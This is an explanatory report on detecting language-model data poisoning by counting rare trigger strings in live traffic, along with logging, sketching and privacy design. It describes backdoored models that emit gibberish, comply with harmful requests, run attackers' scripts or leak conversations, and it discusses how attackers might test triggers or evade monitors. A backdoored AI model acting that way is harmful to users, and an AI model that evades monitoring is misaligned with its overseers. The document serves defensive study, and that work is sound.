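# Monitoring LLM traffic for spikes in rare tokens as a sign of data poisoning

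## Why might a rare token be a sign of data poisoning?

Data poisoning means planting chosen examples in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Large language models (LLMs) are vulnerable to it because their developers train them on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker can use poisoning to give a model a hidden behaviour that starts only when a particular string appears in its input. Researchers who build such attacks to study them have mostly picked strings that almost nobody would otherwise type. A sudden increase in prompts containing such a string could therefore mean that someone is testing or using the hidden behaviour in a deployed model.

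### One poisoned document

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. If a string in that text is always followed by the same kind of text, the model will tend to produce that kind of text after the string.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published an example of a poisoned document that uses a rare string, `<SUDO>`, as a trigger. The document opens with an ordinary sentence about how plant cells take up inorganic phosphate, followed by `<SUDO>` and a long run of random words and symbols in several languages. A model trained on a few hundred such documents, each with a different ordinary opening, can learn to write gibberish after `<SUDO>` while writing normally everywhere else.

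The gibberish is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only under a particular condition. The string or other condition in the input that sets it off is called the trigger, which here is `<SUDO>`. A trigger can be one token or several in a row, so "rare string" is a more useful term than "rare token". It means a token, word or short sequence of tokens that normally appears in very few prompts. Small differences in spelling can change how rare a string is. The lower-case word "sudo" is an everyday command on Unix computers and appears in many programming questions, while `<SUDO>` appears in far fewer.

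Some data poisoning doesn't create a backdoor. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack that plants text favouring one entity over another in public discussions. A small model whose training text was 0.1% poison preferred the favoured entity 73.9% of the time, compared with 55.3% for a clean model of the same size. No particular string is needed to trigger that preference, so an operator (the company or team that runs a deployed model) would have no trigger string to count in its traffic.

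### How few documents are enough

The plant-cell document comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study that Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published in October 2025. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed safer under that assumption because an attacker would need an unrealistic volume of poison. The study tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

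They trained models from scratch at four sizes: 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, or about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from a real document, then `<SUDO>`, then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a tokenizer's vocabulary. To separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean data, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times, producing 72 models.

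To test each model, the team had it continue 300 clean text excerpts, both with and without `<SUDO>` at the end. They scored the continuations by perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are. A perplexity of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens at each step, and gibberish scores far higher than fluent prose. The team counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

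With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size finished training with an increase above 200. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained roughly 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The outcome therefore depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. A filter on the training data would have to find nearly all of a few hundred documents among hundreds of billions of tokens, which is one reason for developers to keep monitoring a model after its release.

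The result has limits, some of which Anthropic lists. Gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour that is easy to plant, and earlier research found it harder to make models write vulnerable code or drop their safety training. The largest model was also far smaller than today's leading systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the finding makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

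Later training can weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested this with a related backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, where it worked almost every time directly after the poisoning. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened it. Fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that shapes a model into an assistant, weakened it more. The backdoor almost disappeared after the team fine-tuned the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers.

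More recent work is less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried a much harder behaviour, planting a backdoor that makes a computer-using agent download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining text and kept every later stage clean. One of their triggers was a rare string of ten half-width East Asian full stops. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, their 4-billion-parameter agent still issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 10.5% of the test prompts. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run.

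A few hundred poisoned documents have been enough to teach mid-sized models a crude behaviour, but ten times as many taught a dangerous behaviour only weakly. Weak backdoors still matter for monitoring. In the 0.1% setting, the rare string worked in just 1.8% of single attempts, so an attacker who relied on it would have to send it many times, and counting rare tokens can pick up that repetition.

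### Why attackers have favoured rare strings

The preference for short, odd strings as triggers dates from a time when most language models were classifiers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, imagined an attacker who trains a backdoor into a model and publishes it for others to download and fine-tune. This method differs from planting documents on the web, but the type of backdoor is the same. As triggers, they chose "cf", "mn", "bb", "tq" and "mb" because each appeared fewer than 5,000 times in a large collection of books that developers commonly used for pretraining.

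One of their example reviews calls a film lifeless, and the poisoned classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being positive. Inserting "cf" before "lifeless" raised that to 100%. In one typical setting, the triggers flipped every negative review in the test set to positive, while accuracy on untouched reviews was 92.3%, against 92.9% for a clean model. Someone who checked only accuracy on untouched reviews would have had little reason for suspicion.

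Kurita and colleagues explain why a common word would make a poor trigger. If the trigger were "the", the backdoor would activate on all sorts of unrelated text and the model's owner would soon notice. Fine-tuning would also tend to erase the backdoor. Training adjusts a model's internal representation of a word mainly when the word appears in the training text, so ordinary uses of a common word would keep correcting its representation, while a rare word's would stay almost unchanged. A rare string also has few competing associations. The poisoned documents may supply nearly everything the model learns about `<SUDO>`, for example.

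Later experiments support the first of these points. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained never issued the malicious command on a standard set of command-line requests. When the team removed the trigger from its own attack prompts, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples.

Souly and colleagues tested how closely an input must match the trigger by using near-triggers, strings that look like the trigger but differ from it. The trigger in this test was three Latin-sounding words, "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", rather than `<SUDO>`. In one experiment they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned to make it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. One such model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that lacked it. Given a near-trigger, it behaved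 93% of the time as though no trigger were present.

That result comes from a single model and a single trigger, and in 7% of cases a near miss was enough. Precision also changed during training. In the Pythia experiments, the model confused near-triggers with the real one more often just after a burst of poison, then quickly learned the difference as it trained on clean text. Still, the backdoor generally needs the exact trigger, so people who happen to type something similar will rarely expose it. A monitor that counts `<SUDO>` and "sudo" as the same token would hide a handful of suspicious prompts among thousands of innocent ones.

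Rare triggers are convenient for attackers but not necessary. Kurita and colleagues got the same perfect flip rate as with rare tokens when they used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia. Any method that looks only for rare triggers therefore has a serious gap, because it can miss triggers made of ordinary text.

The same paper contains an early attempt to use rarity to detect the attack. The team inserted every word of the vocabulary, one at a time, into sample texts, recorded how often each word flipped the classifier's answer, and plotted that rate against the word's frequency in the book collection. For film reviews and offensive posts, the triggers stood out as rare words that flipped the answer unusually often. They stood out less clearly for spam, where the attack itself had worked less well. Rarity alone would not have identified the triggers, since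 many harmless words are just as rare, so the team also had to measure each word's effect on the model.

### Counting strings across many prompts

For a deployed model, the second sign could be a change over time. The operator logs live traffic, meaning all the user text, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model), retrieved documents and tool outputs sent to the model. Software counts how often each rare string appears within a window, which is a fixed period or number of prompts. It compares each count with a baseline, which records the normal counts and how much they vary, and raises an alarm when a count rises unusually.

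A frequency monitor watches LLM traffic for spikes in rare tokens. The case for it is an inference from how backdoors behave in the laboratory, as there is no known published trial on LLM traffic. An attacker picks a string that hardly anyone uses so that ordinary prompts are unlikely to trigger the backdoor. Because the string is so rare, even modest use of it will be well above its usual frequency. Suppose a string normally appears in two of an operator's ten million daily prompts, and one day appears in forty. Forty prompts are a negligible part of the traffic, but they are twenty times the usual number for that string.

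Most of the published defences that inspect a model's input are per-prompt detectors, which check each prompt or response separately and keep no count across the traffic. One common design looks for tokens that are surprising in their context, such as "cf" in the middle of a film review. Souly and colleagues point out that real-world text is full of anomalies, many of which will set off such a detector. Customers routinely paste in part numbers, passwords, misspelt names and fragments of computer logs. In the example above, each of the forty prompts is exactly as strange as the two that arrived the day before, so a per-prompt detector can't detect the increase. A frequency monitor can ignore strange strings as long as they stay at their usual level.

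If an attacker uses the trigger only once, a per-prompt detector is more useful than a frequency monitor because it has a chance of catching that single prompt. A frequency monitor has almost no chance, because any large service constantly receives strings it has never seen before, and one more doesn't amount to a rise. A rise also doesn't prove poisoning, since a new product name or a faulty script that sends the same code thousands of times would produce one too.

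Official guidance supports monitoring usage, but only in general terms. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning among the risks that set AI apart from other software. Under the code, operators and developers should continuously analyse their system logs for anomalies, according to TechRepublic's *UK Announces 'World-First' Cyber Code of Practice*. Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of monitoring requirements in AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* adds that the code recommends automated detection of unusual activity, including data manipulation, but neither summary mentions counting strings.

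A draft standard for LLM applications comes a little closer in its chapter *V.8 Monitoring and Anomaly Detection*, which calls for continuous monitoring for anomalies such as "unexpected spikes in usage", and for alerts when canary tokens appear in logs. A canary token is a marker string that a defender plants so that its appearance elsewhere reveals a leak. The defender can search for that exact string, but an operator worried about a backdoor does not know which string the attacker chose and so has to count a very large number of them.

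## When would a trigger appear in live traffic?

A frequency monitor can count a trigger only once it appears in a prompt. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so there is little to notice before then. A backdoor could go unused in a deployed model for months without adding any unusual prompts to the logs.

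A trigger could reach the model in four ways. An attacker might type it to test or use a backdoor. The model might read it in a web page, file or tool output while working for an innocent user. People who have heard about a trigger might try it out of curiosity. Finally, an attacker might plant it in conversations or ratings that the operator will later use for training. The table shows what each would look like in the logs, as inferred from how the attacks work rather than measured.

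| How the trigger arrives | Prompts to expect | Accounts | Part of the input | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker tests or uses a backdoor | One to a few hundred for testing, more for regular use | One or a few, many if the attacker shares the trigger | User text, sometimes the system prompt | After the poisoning |
| The model reads planted content | One to many thousands, depending on how many users' models read it | Many unrelated accounts, or one chosen victim | Retrieved documents, files, tool output | After the poisoning |
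| Curious people type a published trigger | A short burst after publicity | Many, with a few prompts each | User text | After publication, and the model may not be poisoned at all |
| An attacker plants future training data | About a hundred to several thousand, perhaps over months | One or many | User text, often in conversations with ratings | Before the poisoned training run |

### An attacker tests or uses a backdoor

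An attacker who plants documents on the web can't see whether a developer trained a model on them, or whether later training weakened the backdoor. If the model is available only as an online service, the attacker has to send the trigger and read the reply to find out. Such tests are most likely just after a new model's release, when the attacker can first run them.

The number of test prompts an attacker needs depends on how reliably the backdoor works. The Llama model that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned complied with 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger, so one prompt would usually be enough. The string of full stops that Hu and colleagues used worked in only 1.8% of single attempts. At that rate, an attacker who wrote a new prompt around the trigger each time would need about 56 attempts, on average, to get one success. A 95% chance of at least one success would require 165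 attempts, because the chance of all of them failing, 0.982^165, is just under 0.05.

A sensible attacker would keep the trigger and vary the text around it, because resending the same prompt would be less efficient. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance of success, 32 attempts at one prompt would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. Hu and colleagues measured 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of prompts. A count of the trigger would include all of the attacker's tests, but software that looks for duplicate prompts would miss them.

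Backdoors can be stronger than that. Hu and colleagues report a headline success rate of roughly 92% with the same model size and share of poisoned text, and their attack occasionally worked even when poison made up 0.0005% of the text. An attacker with a strong backdoor could confirm that it works with very few prompts.

Some attackers have no reason to test a trigger on the operator's service. If the developer has released the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), an attacker can test the trigger on a private copy. Someone who publishes a poisoned checkpoint (a saved set of weights) can test it before uploading it. In either case, the trigger may first appear in an operator's traffic during the attack.

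If a backdoor works on one request at a time, its trigger will appear more often in regular use than in testing. For example, a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests has to be included in each of them. An attacker could divide the requests among several accounts to keep the count per account low, but the total would be unchanged. Sharing or selling the trigger would raise the total.

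### The model reads the trigger in a page or file

Anthropic gives the example of someone who embeds a trigger in particular websites to make models unusable when they retrieve content from those sites. If a user asks for a summary of such a page, the model takes in the trigger with the rest of the text and replies with gibberish. A monitor that counted only user text would miss the trigger, because the user never typed it.

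A backdoor can do more harm in a coding agent, which reads files and runs commands on a user's computer. *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 report from Microsoft (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's machine. Attackers who typed the trigger into their own agent would only be testing this kind of backdoor, because the command would run on their own computer. To reach a victim's computer, they need the trigger to appear in something the victim's agent reads, such as a project's documentation.

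A rare string suits that purpose if the attacker can place text where the agent will find it. How often the string appears then depends on how widely that text is read. A string in a popular software package could reach thousands of accounts in a day, whereas one in a company's private files might appear once. If the string was already on a popular page when the operator built its baseline, the baseline would include those appearances, and the operator would see no rise.

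An attacker who can't place text in a model's traffic has to choose a trigger that will appear there anyway. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) shows how ordinary such a trigger can be. It describes Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its network. Lazarus changes the weights directly, so it isn't data poisoning, but someone who poisons data could aim for a similar trigger.

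TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a Lazarus test in which an agent with 8 billion parameters was repairing a web server. The agent behaved normally for three turns, then issued a command to download and run an outside script after the server returned a "connection refused" error. Developers see that error all the time, so its count would give no hint of an attack. ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* quotes another of Microsoft's examples, a backdoor that activates at midnight when 2027 begins. The number of prompts containing "2027" would certainly rise that night for every model, so the rise wouldn't distinguish poisoned models from clean ones.

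Poisoned training examples can produce equally ordinary triggers. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes models trained to repair security flaws correctly in code from normal projects, but to add an extra line to code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The models recognised kernel code from its file paths and style. The training data included other operating-system kernels so that only Linux would set off the behaviour. A developer working on the Linux kernel would activate the backdoor just by asking the model for help.

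Researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo also used a trigger with no distinctive subject. According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026), the trigger was the length of the input, and they planted the backdoor with as few as 90 poisoned examples. In one demonstration, the model wrote the conversation so far into a fake email command in 75% of trials once the conversation exceeded 700 tokens. An innocent user could reach that length by continuing to chat. A frequency monitor would have no rare string to count for backdoors like these.

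### Curious people type a published trigger

Anyone who has read about `<SUDO>` could paste it into a chatbot to see what happens. After news coverage, an operator might find the string in prompts from hundreds of accounts, each of which sent it only once or twice. This is a guess about how people behave, but it would produce the kind of rise that a frequency monitor looks for, in a string that has served as a trigger.

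An operator can learn very little about its own model from such a burst. Souly and colleagues planted `<SUDO>` only in experimental models, so people who type it into a commercial chatbot are most likely testing a model without that backdoor. The operator could often explain the rise by searching the news for the string. An attacker who reused a published trigger would be harder to spot, because their few prompts would be mixed in with those from curious users.

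### An attacker plants strings in future training data

Some operators save conversations, along with users' ratings of the replies, and train later models on them. A user can therefore plant a trigger string in the next model's training data. The string appears in live traffic before it can affect training, so the operator has a chance to see it first.

Early research on poisoned ratings looked at human feedback, where people compare a model's replies and the developer trains the model to prefer the ones they chose. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), by Rando and Tramèr, describes how an attacker can add "SUDO" to harmful prompts and mark the harmful reply as the better one. Rando and Tramèr poisoned 5% of the feedback for a model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a conversation about easy places to rob ended in "SUDO", and the model replied that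 it would rob the library because it was open late. They chose such examples to show the attack at its strongest.

A 5% share would be hard to hide, since 5,000 of every 100,000 rated conversations would contain the trigger. Other attacks need far fewer examples. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) planted 100 examples in the data used to teach models to follow instructions, with "James Bond" as the trigger. The poisoned models misclassified texts that mentioned the name, but their accuracy on ordinary tests was unaffected. Larger models were more vulnerable, and one with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many of these errors as one with 770 million. Planted examples with correct labels would be harder for a reviewer to spot, and even with those the error rate reached 55.6%.

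If an attacker had sent those 100 examples through a chatbot, the name "James Bond" would have been a poor clue, because plenty of people talk about him. An invented word that appeared in 100 conversations would be much easier to find.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The attacker writes a prompt that sometimes produces the falsehood they want, upvotes the reply when it appears and downvotes the alternatives. When the developer trains on those votes, the model becomes more likely to repeat the falsehood to other users.

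Hillel and colleagues used this method to plant invented facts and false financial news, and to make a model write less secure code. None of these attacks needs a trigger. A frequency monitor might still catch some attempts, because someone who plants facts about an invented company has to keep mentioning its name. But a campaign to make code less secure could consist entirely of ordinary programming requests.

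The number of conversations an attacker must send also depends on how the operator selects its training data. If the operator picks 1% of all conversations at random, the attacker would have to send about 10,000 to get 100 examples into the training set. If the operator keeps every rated conversation, 100 rated conversations would be enough, and the attacker could send one a day for 100 days without making any daily count look unusual. A count across the whole training set just before the training run would still show 100 uses of a string that normally appears a handful of times.

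Planted text can also come from outside the conversation. Some developers train agents on recordings of other agents at work. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page, and if a recorded agent followed them, its mistake could become a training example. The trigger string would then appear in tool output, under the developer's own account.

### How early would an alarm come?

By the time an attacker types a trigger to use a backdoor, or a victim's model reads one in a web page, the model has already been poisoned, so an alarm can only limit the harm that follows. Suppose users' models read a planted page 500 times a day, evenly spread, and the monitor raises an alarm at the twentieth appearance, after about an hour. Blocking the string immediately would protect the other 480 users that day, but the first 20 would already have received the backdoor's output.

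Whether that counts as early depends on what the backdoor does. If it produces gibberish, twenty bad replies are a nuisance, but if it makes agents run an attacker's script, twenty sets of passwords could already have been stolen. An attacker with a reliable backdoor and a single victim needs to use the trigger only once, which would produce no spike. Attackers who have to test an unreliable backdoor first are easier to catch in time, if they test it on the operator's service and leave a gap before the real attack.

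If an attacker plants conversations and ratings for a model to be trained on, monitoring can raise an alarm before training creates the backdoor. The operator can then remove the suspicious examples and train on the rest. A web-connected model might also retrieve poisoned pages before a later model trains on them, though a few hundred obscure pages would seldom come up in searches.

All of this evidence comes from experiments. Hu and colleagues, Hillel and colleagues and AISLE describe backdoors or false beliefs that researchers planted themselves, and none of them describes a case from a real operator's traffic. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus either, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the research justified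 preparation but the talk of sleeper agents "gets ahead of the evidence".

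## What must be logged and counted?

If someone asks a company's chatbot to summarise a web page that contains `<SUDO>`, the operator's software can count that appearance only if it records everything the model received, puts the text into a consistent form, splits it into strings, updates a count for each one and stores the results. An error at any step can cause the trigger to be missed or counted more than once. There is no known published design for such a pipeline on LLM traffic, but its parts exist in logging standards, software for spotting news trends and AI companies' existing abuse monitoring.

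### Recording everything the model reads

The log has to cover all live traffic, because the user in this example never typed `<SUDO>`. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) also treat any metadata that can affect the reply as part of the input. One of the four backdoors they tested has its trigger in the instructions or system prompt, which a chatbot's users normally don't see.

The monitor should label the source of each piece of text, because a rare token that appears forty times across user messages requires a different investigation from one that appears forty times in a single web page. Each record should also include the time, account, conversation and model version.

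Many operators won't have this text unless they change their settings. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for how software reports its own activity, covers calls to language models in its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. By default, software that follows these conventions records details such as the model's name, the number of tokens and any error, but not instructions, inputs or outputs. The operator would know that a request contained 3,000 tokens, but not which tokens they were.

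Operators can opt in to recording the text, but the log may still be incomplete. The conventions call for at least an ID and a relevance score for each retrieved document, so a log could list the page with `<SUDO>` as "doc_123" and leave out its contents. The operator would then have to fetch the page again, and someone might have edited it since. Logging software may also cut long messages short, which would remove a trigger near the end of a long page.

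Sampling can also hide a trigger, because operators often keep only a fraction of their records to save money. If an operator kept a random 1% and a trigger appeared in forty prompts, the sample would have a 67% chance of containing none of them. The software should therefore count strings before it discards any records. OpenTelemetry allows for this with an optional hook, a piece of the operator's own code that can send the full text to separate storage whether or not the record is in the sample.

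### Normalising the text

Software that counts words usually normalises text first, so that slightly different forms of a word are counted together. *SigniTrend*, by Schubert, Weiler and Kriegel, describes a system that finds new topics in news and Twitter posts. It removes very common words and reduces the rest to their stems, so "buys" and "buying" count as the same word. This makes sense for news, but similar processing can destroy a trigger.

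Converting text to lower case and removing punctuation would merge `<SUDO>` with "sudo". Removing punctuation would also delete the ten half-width full stops that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger. A common form of Unicode normalisation, which merges different versions of the same character, would convert them to ordinary Chinese and Japanese full stops. People sometimes type those in a row to show a pause, so the trigger would become less rare.

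A safer design counts the exact text and uses a normalised copy only to group similar strings. If an attacker tried ten spellings of a trigger, the exact counts would be small but the group's total would show the activity. This requires roughly twice as much counting.

Privacy software can cause the same damage. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a security platform at Cisco that stores prompts where customers allow it, and anonymises or minimises personal data. A filter that replaced anything resembling a password with a placeholder could also replace a random-looking trigger. The operator would have to count strings before such a filter ran, which makes the privacy of the counts more important.

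### Chat history and busy accounts

Chatbots usually send the model the whole conversation again at each turn, because the model doesn't retain earlier requests. If the page with `<SUDO>` enters a twenty-turn conversation at the first turn, the string will appear in twenty requests. Two such conversations would produce forty appearances from two readings of the page, as many as in the earlier example's spike.

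To avoid this, the software can store a short fingerprint of each message and count the message only the first time it appears in a conversation. Counting only the newest user message would be simpler, but it would miss tool output and any text in a made-up conversation history, which an attacker with direct access to the model could send. OpenTelemetry has a field for a conversation ID, but software fills it in only when an ID is available. Without one, the operator has to match requests by the messages they share.

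A single busy account can also inflate a string's count, such as one whose faulty script sends the same error code 50,000 times in a day. If the monitor counts each string at most once per account per window, the script would add only one to the window's count, while a planted page that 480 users' models read would still add 480.

Counting only accounts would hide some attackers, though. If the attacker who needed 165 attempts to test an unreliable backdoor made them all from one account, they would add only one to the count. The operator should therefore store the number of new messages as well as the number of accounts. A rise in messages from one account could come from a broken script or an attacker testing a backdoor, and someone would have to read a few of the messages to find out which.

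A business might serve thousands of people through a single account, and counting that account once would hide a trigger spreading among them. If the business sends an identifier for each end user, the monitor can count those identifiers instead. An attacker could open many accounts, but that would raise the number of accounts using the string and make it easier to spot.

### Tokens, words or short sequences

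The software then has to split each message into the units it will count. The model's own tokens are the easiest choice, because its vocabulary is fixed at perhaps 100,000 or 200,000 tokens. Keeping an exact count for each would take less than a megabyte of memory.

But a rare string can consist entirely of common tokens. A tokenizer might split `<SUDO>` into "<", "SU", "DO" and ">". Angle brackets appear in every web page's code, and "SU" and "DO" appear in many ordinary words written in capitals. If "DO" normally appeared 200,000 times a day, forty uses of the trigger would raise that count by 0.02%. None of the four single-token counts would look unusual, even though the four tokens hardly ever appear in that order.

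| Unit | How `<SUDO>` would appear | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Probably as several common tokens | Small, fixed list to count | Misses rare combinations of common tokens |
| Whole word | As one rare word, if the software keeps capitals and punctuation | Easy for people to read | Misses rare combinations of common words, and works badly in languages without spaces |
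| Short token sequence | As one rare sequence of about four tokens | Finds rare combinations in any language | Far more strings to count |

Counting whole words would work well for `<SUDO>` and for "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", in which every word is rare. It would fail for a trigger such as "purple kettle theorem", because people use all three words separately. Counting short sequences of words would find it. The sequences can be shorter than the trigger, because the count for an unusual part of a long trigger will rise along with the count for the whole. One trigger can therefore raise the counts of several overlapping sequences, which the software should report together as one event.

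Sequence counts depend on the tokenizer. Many tokenizers treat a space as part of the token after it, so `<SUDO>` can start with a different token in the middle of a sentence than at the beginning of a line. If the operator moves to a model with a different tokenizer, new sequence counts won't match the old ones. Word counts don't depend on the tokenizer, which is a good reason to keep both.

The number of possible token sequences grows exponentially with length. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion pairs and 10^20 sequences of four. Real traffic contains only a tiny fraction of these, but a 1,000-token message still has 1,000 single tokens, 999 pairs, 998 sequences of three, and so on, for a total of 4,990 sequences of up to five tokens. Ten million such messages a day would produce about 50 billion occurrences to count.

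Longer units also repeat less often, so there are more distinct ones to count. In a set of news articles from 2013, Schubert and colleagues found 300,141 distinct word stems but 71.3 million distinct pairs. Each stem appeared 189 times on average, and each pair nine times. The words in a pair occurred together but were not necessarily adjacent, so the figures for adjacent tokens would differ.

### Storing billions of counts

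Engineers often store very large sets of counts in a count-min sketch, a compact table of approximate counts. *An Improved Data Stream Summary* (Cormode and Muthukrishnan, 2003) introduced it for data that arrives too fast and in too much variety for every item to have its own counter. The sketch uses hash functions, which convert any string to a number in a fixed range and always give the same number for the same string.

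The table starts with a zero in every cell, and each row has its own hash function. It works as follows:

1. When `<SUDO>` arrives, the hash function for each row picks one cell in that row.
2. The software adds one to each of those cells.
3. To look up `<SUDO>` later, the software finds the same cells and takes the smallest number in them.

Different strings sometimes share a cell, which makes its number too high. If the cells for `<SUDO>` contain 2,310, 9 and 5, the sketch estimates 5, because other strings have added the least to that cell. The estimate is never below the true count, since sharing a cell can only raise its number.

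The size of the table determines the possible error. An operator chooses an error setting, ε, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. The table needs e/ε columns and ln(1/δ) rows, both rounded up, where e is about 2.718. For N counted items in total, the estimate is at most εN above the true count with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof uses Markov's inequality: a nonnegative quantity has at most a 1/e chance of reaching e times its average. Other strings add at most εN/e to a given cell on average, so each row has at most a 1/e chance of being wrong by more than εN. The estimate is wrong by that much only if every row is, and each extra row divides the bound on that probability by e.

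If an operator counts a billion items with an error setting of one in a million, an estimate may be too high by up to 1,000. With δ at 1%, the table has about 2.7 million columns and five rows, and needs only 54 megabytes if each counter takes four bytes. But a string that appeared five times could have an estimate of 1,005, and a rise from five to forty could be invisible. The error will often be smaller than the bound, because a few very common strings make up much of any text, but the average counter would still hold a count of about 368.

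Reducing the possible error to one would require a table 1,000 times larger, or about 54 gigabytes. For 50 billion items a day, the table would need about 2.7 terabytes. At that size, the sketch loses much of its advantage over exact counting.

Much of the research on such data streams looks for very frequent items, which Cormode and Muthukrishnan call heavy hitters, whereas a trigger that appears forty times among a billion items is very rare. An operator could instead convert every sequence to an eight-byte code and sort the codes at the end of the day, so that identical codes are grouped together and can be counted exactly. Fifty billion codes would take up 400 gigabytes, a large but ordinary job for a company that runs a language model at this scale. The operator could then discard the codes that appeared only once and those for strings it already knows to be common.

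Approximate tables can still help choose which strings to count exactly. Schubert and colleagues use a hashed table to find words and pairs that may be rising, then check each candidate against an exact index of the text. This check removes false candidates, but it can't recover strings the table never flagged. The table may miss a real rise because it stores an upper bound on each string's normal frequency, which makes a rare string seem too common if it shares its cells with popular ones.

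They tested this by inserting artificial words such as "<X123>" into news text. The system found more of them as the table grew, until enlarging it further stopped helping. The lowest frequency they tried was 0.01, about 2,500 times the share of forty prompts in ten million, so it is unclear how well the method would find a trigger that rare.

### Rare strings are often private

A person's full name, a password or an access key for a company's database may appear only in one account's prompts. A table of rare strings would contain many such secrets, with most of the ordinary text removed, so a thief could find them more easily there than in the original logs.

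The operator can reduce this risk by storing codes instead of strings. A keyed hash uses a secret key to convert each string to a code. The same string always gives the same code, so the software can count codes without storing the text. If the operator used an ordinary hash, a thief could hash a list of common names and passwords and look for matches, but with a keyed hash they can't do this without the key.

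Anyone who has both the table of keyed hashes and the key can still test guesses about the strings, so the operator should store the two separately. Changing the key regularly would limit the damage from a theft, but the operator would have to restart the baseline because the new codes wouldn't match the old ones. Investigators also can't read a string from its code, so the operator has to keep a link from each code to the original prompts and control who can follow it.

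Many privacy systems go further and hide anything that too few people share. Anthropic's Clio, a tool for studying how people use Claude, has a model summarise conversations without identifying details, groups similar summaries and discards groups that are too small. This is useful for learning how many people ask for help with code, but it would be a poor way to find a trigger. The summaries would probably leave out a meaningless string, and a minimum group size of 50 accounts, for example, would hide a trigger used by 40.

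Differential privacy adds random noise to counts before anyone sees them, which mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one account's data hardly changes the probability of any result. Publishing a rare string can reveal a secret, however small its count, so the software also has to leave out strings whose noisy counts fall below a cutoff.

If each account contributes only one string and the noise follows a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1, the cutoff has to be about 14 to limit the chance of publishing a string from a single account to one in a million. A string from five accounts would then have about a 1 in 18,000 chance of being published, while one from forty accounts would almost certainly be published. But real accounts send thousands of different strings, and in this simple scheme the noise must grow in proportion to that number, which would hide even a string from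 forty accounts.

The conflict is smaller if software may count every hashed string and the limits apply only when a person wants to read one. Anthropic already controls access to retained conversations in this way. According to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, staff can't read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in particular cases, such as after an automated system flags possible harm, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. A frequency monitor's alarm could be another reason to open a few conversations, without giving anyone access to the whole table.

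### What the major providers keep

A company that builds a product on someone else's model can log its own traffic regardless of what the model's provider keeps, but it sees only its own users. The provider receives traffic from many companies, so it could notice a trigger that appeared once in each of forty products, if its terms allow it to keep enough data.

The table shows the default terms for developers and business customers in late 2026. The terms come from OpenAI's API documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Google's *Abuse monitoring* and Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*.

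| Service | What the provider keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses | Usually up to 30 days |
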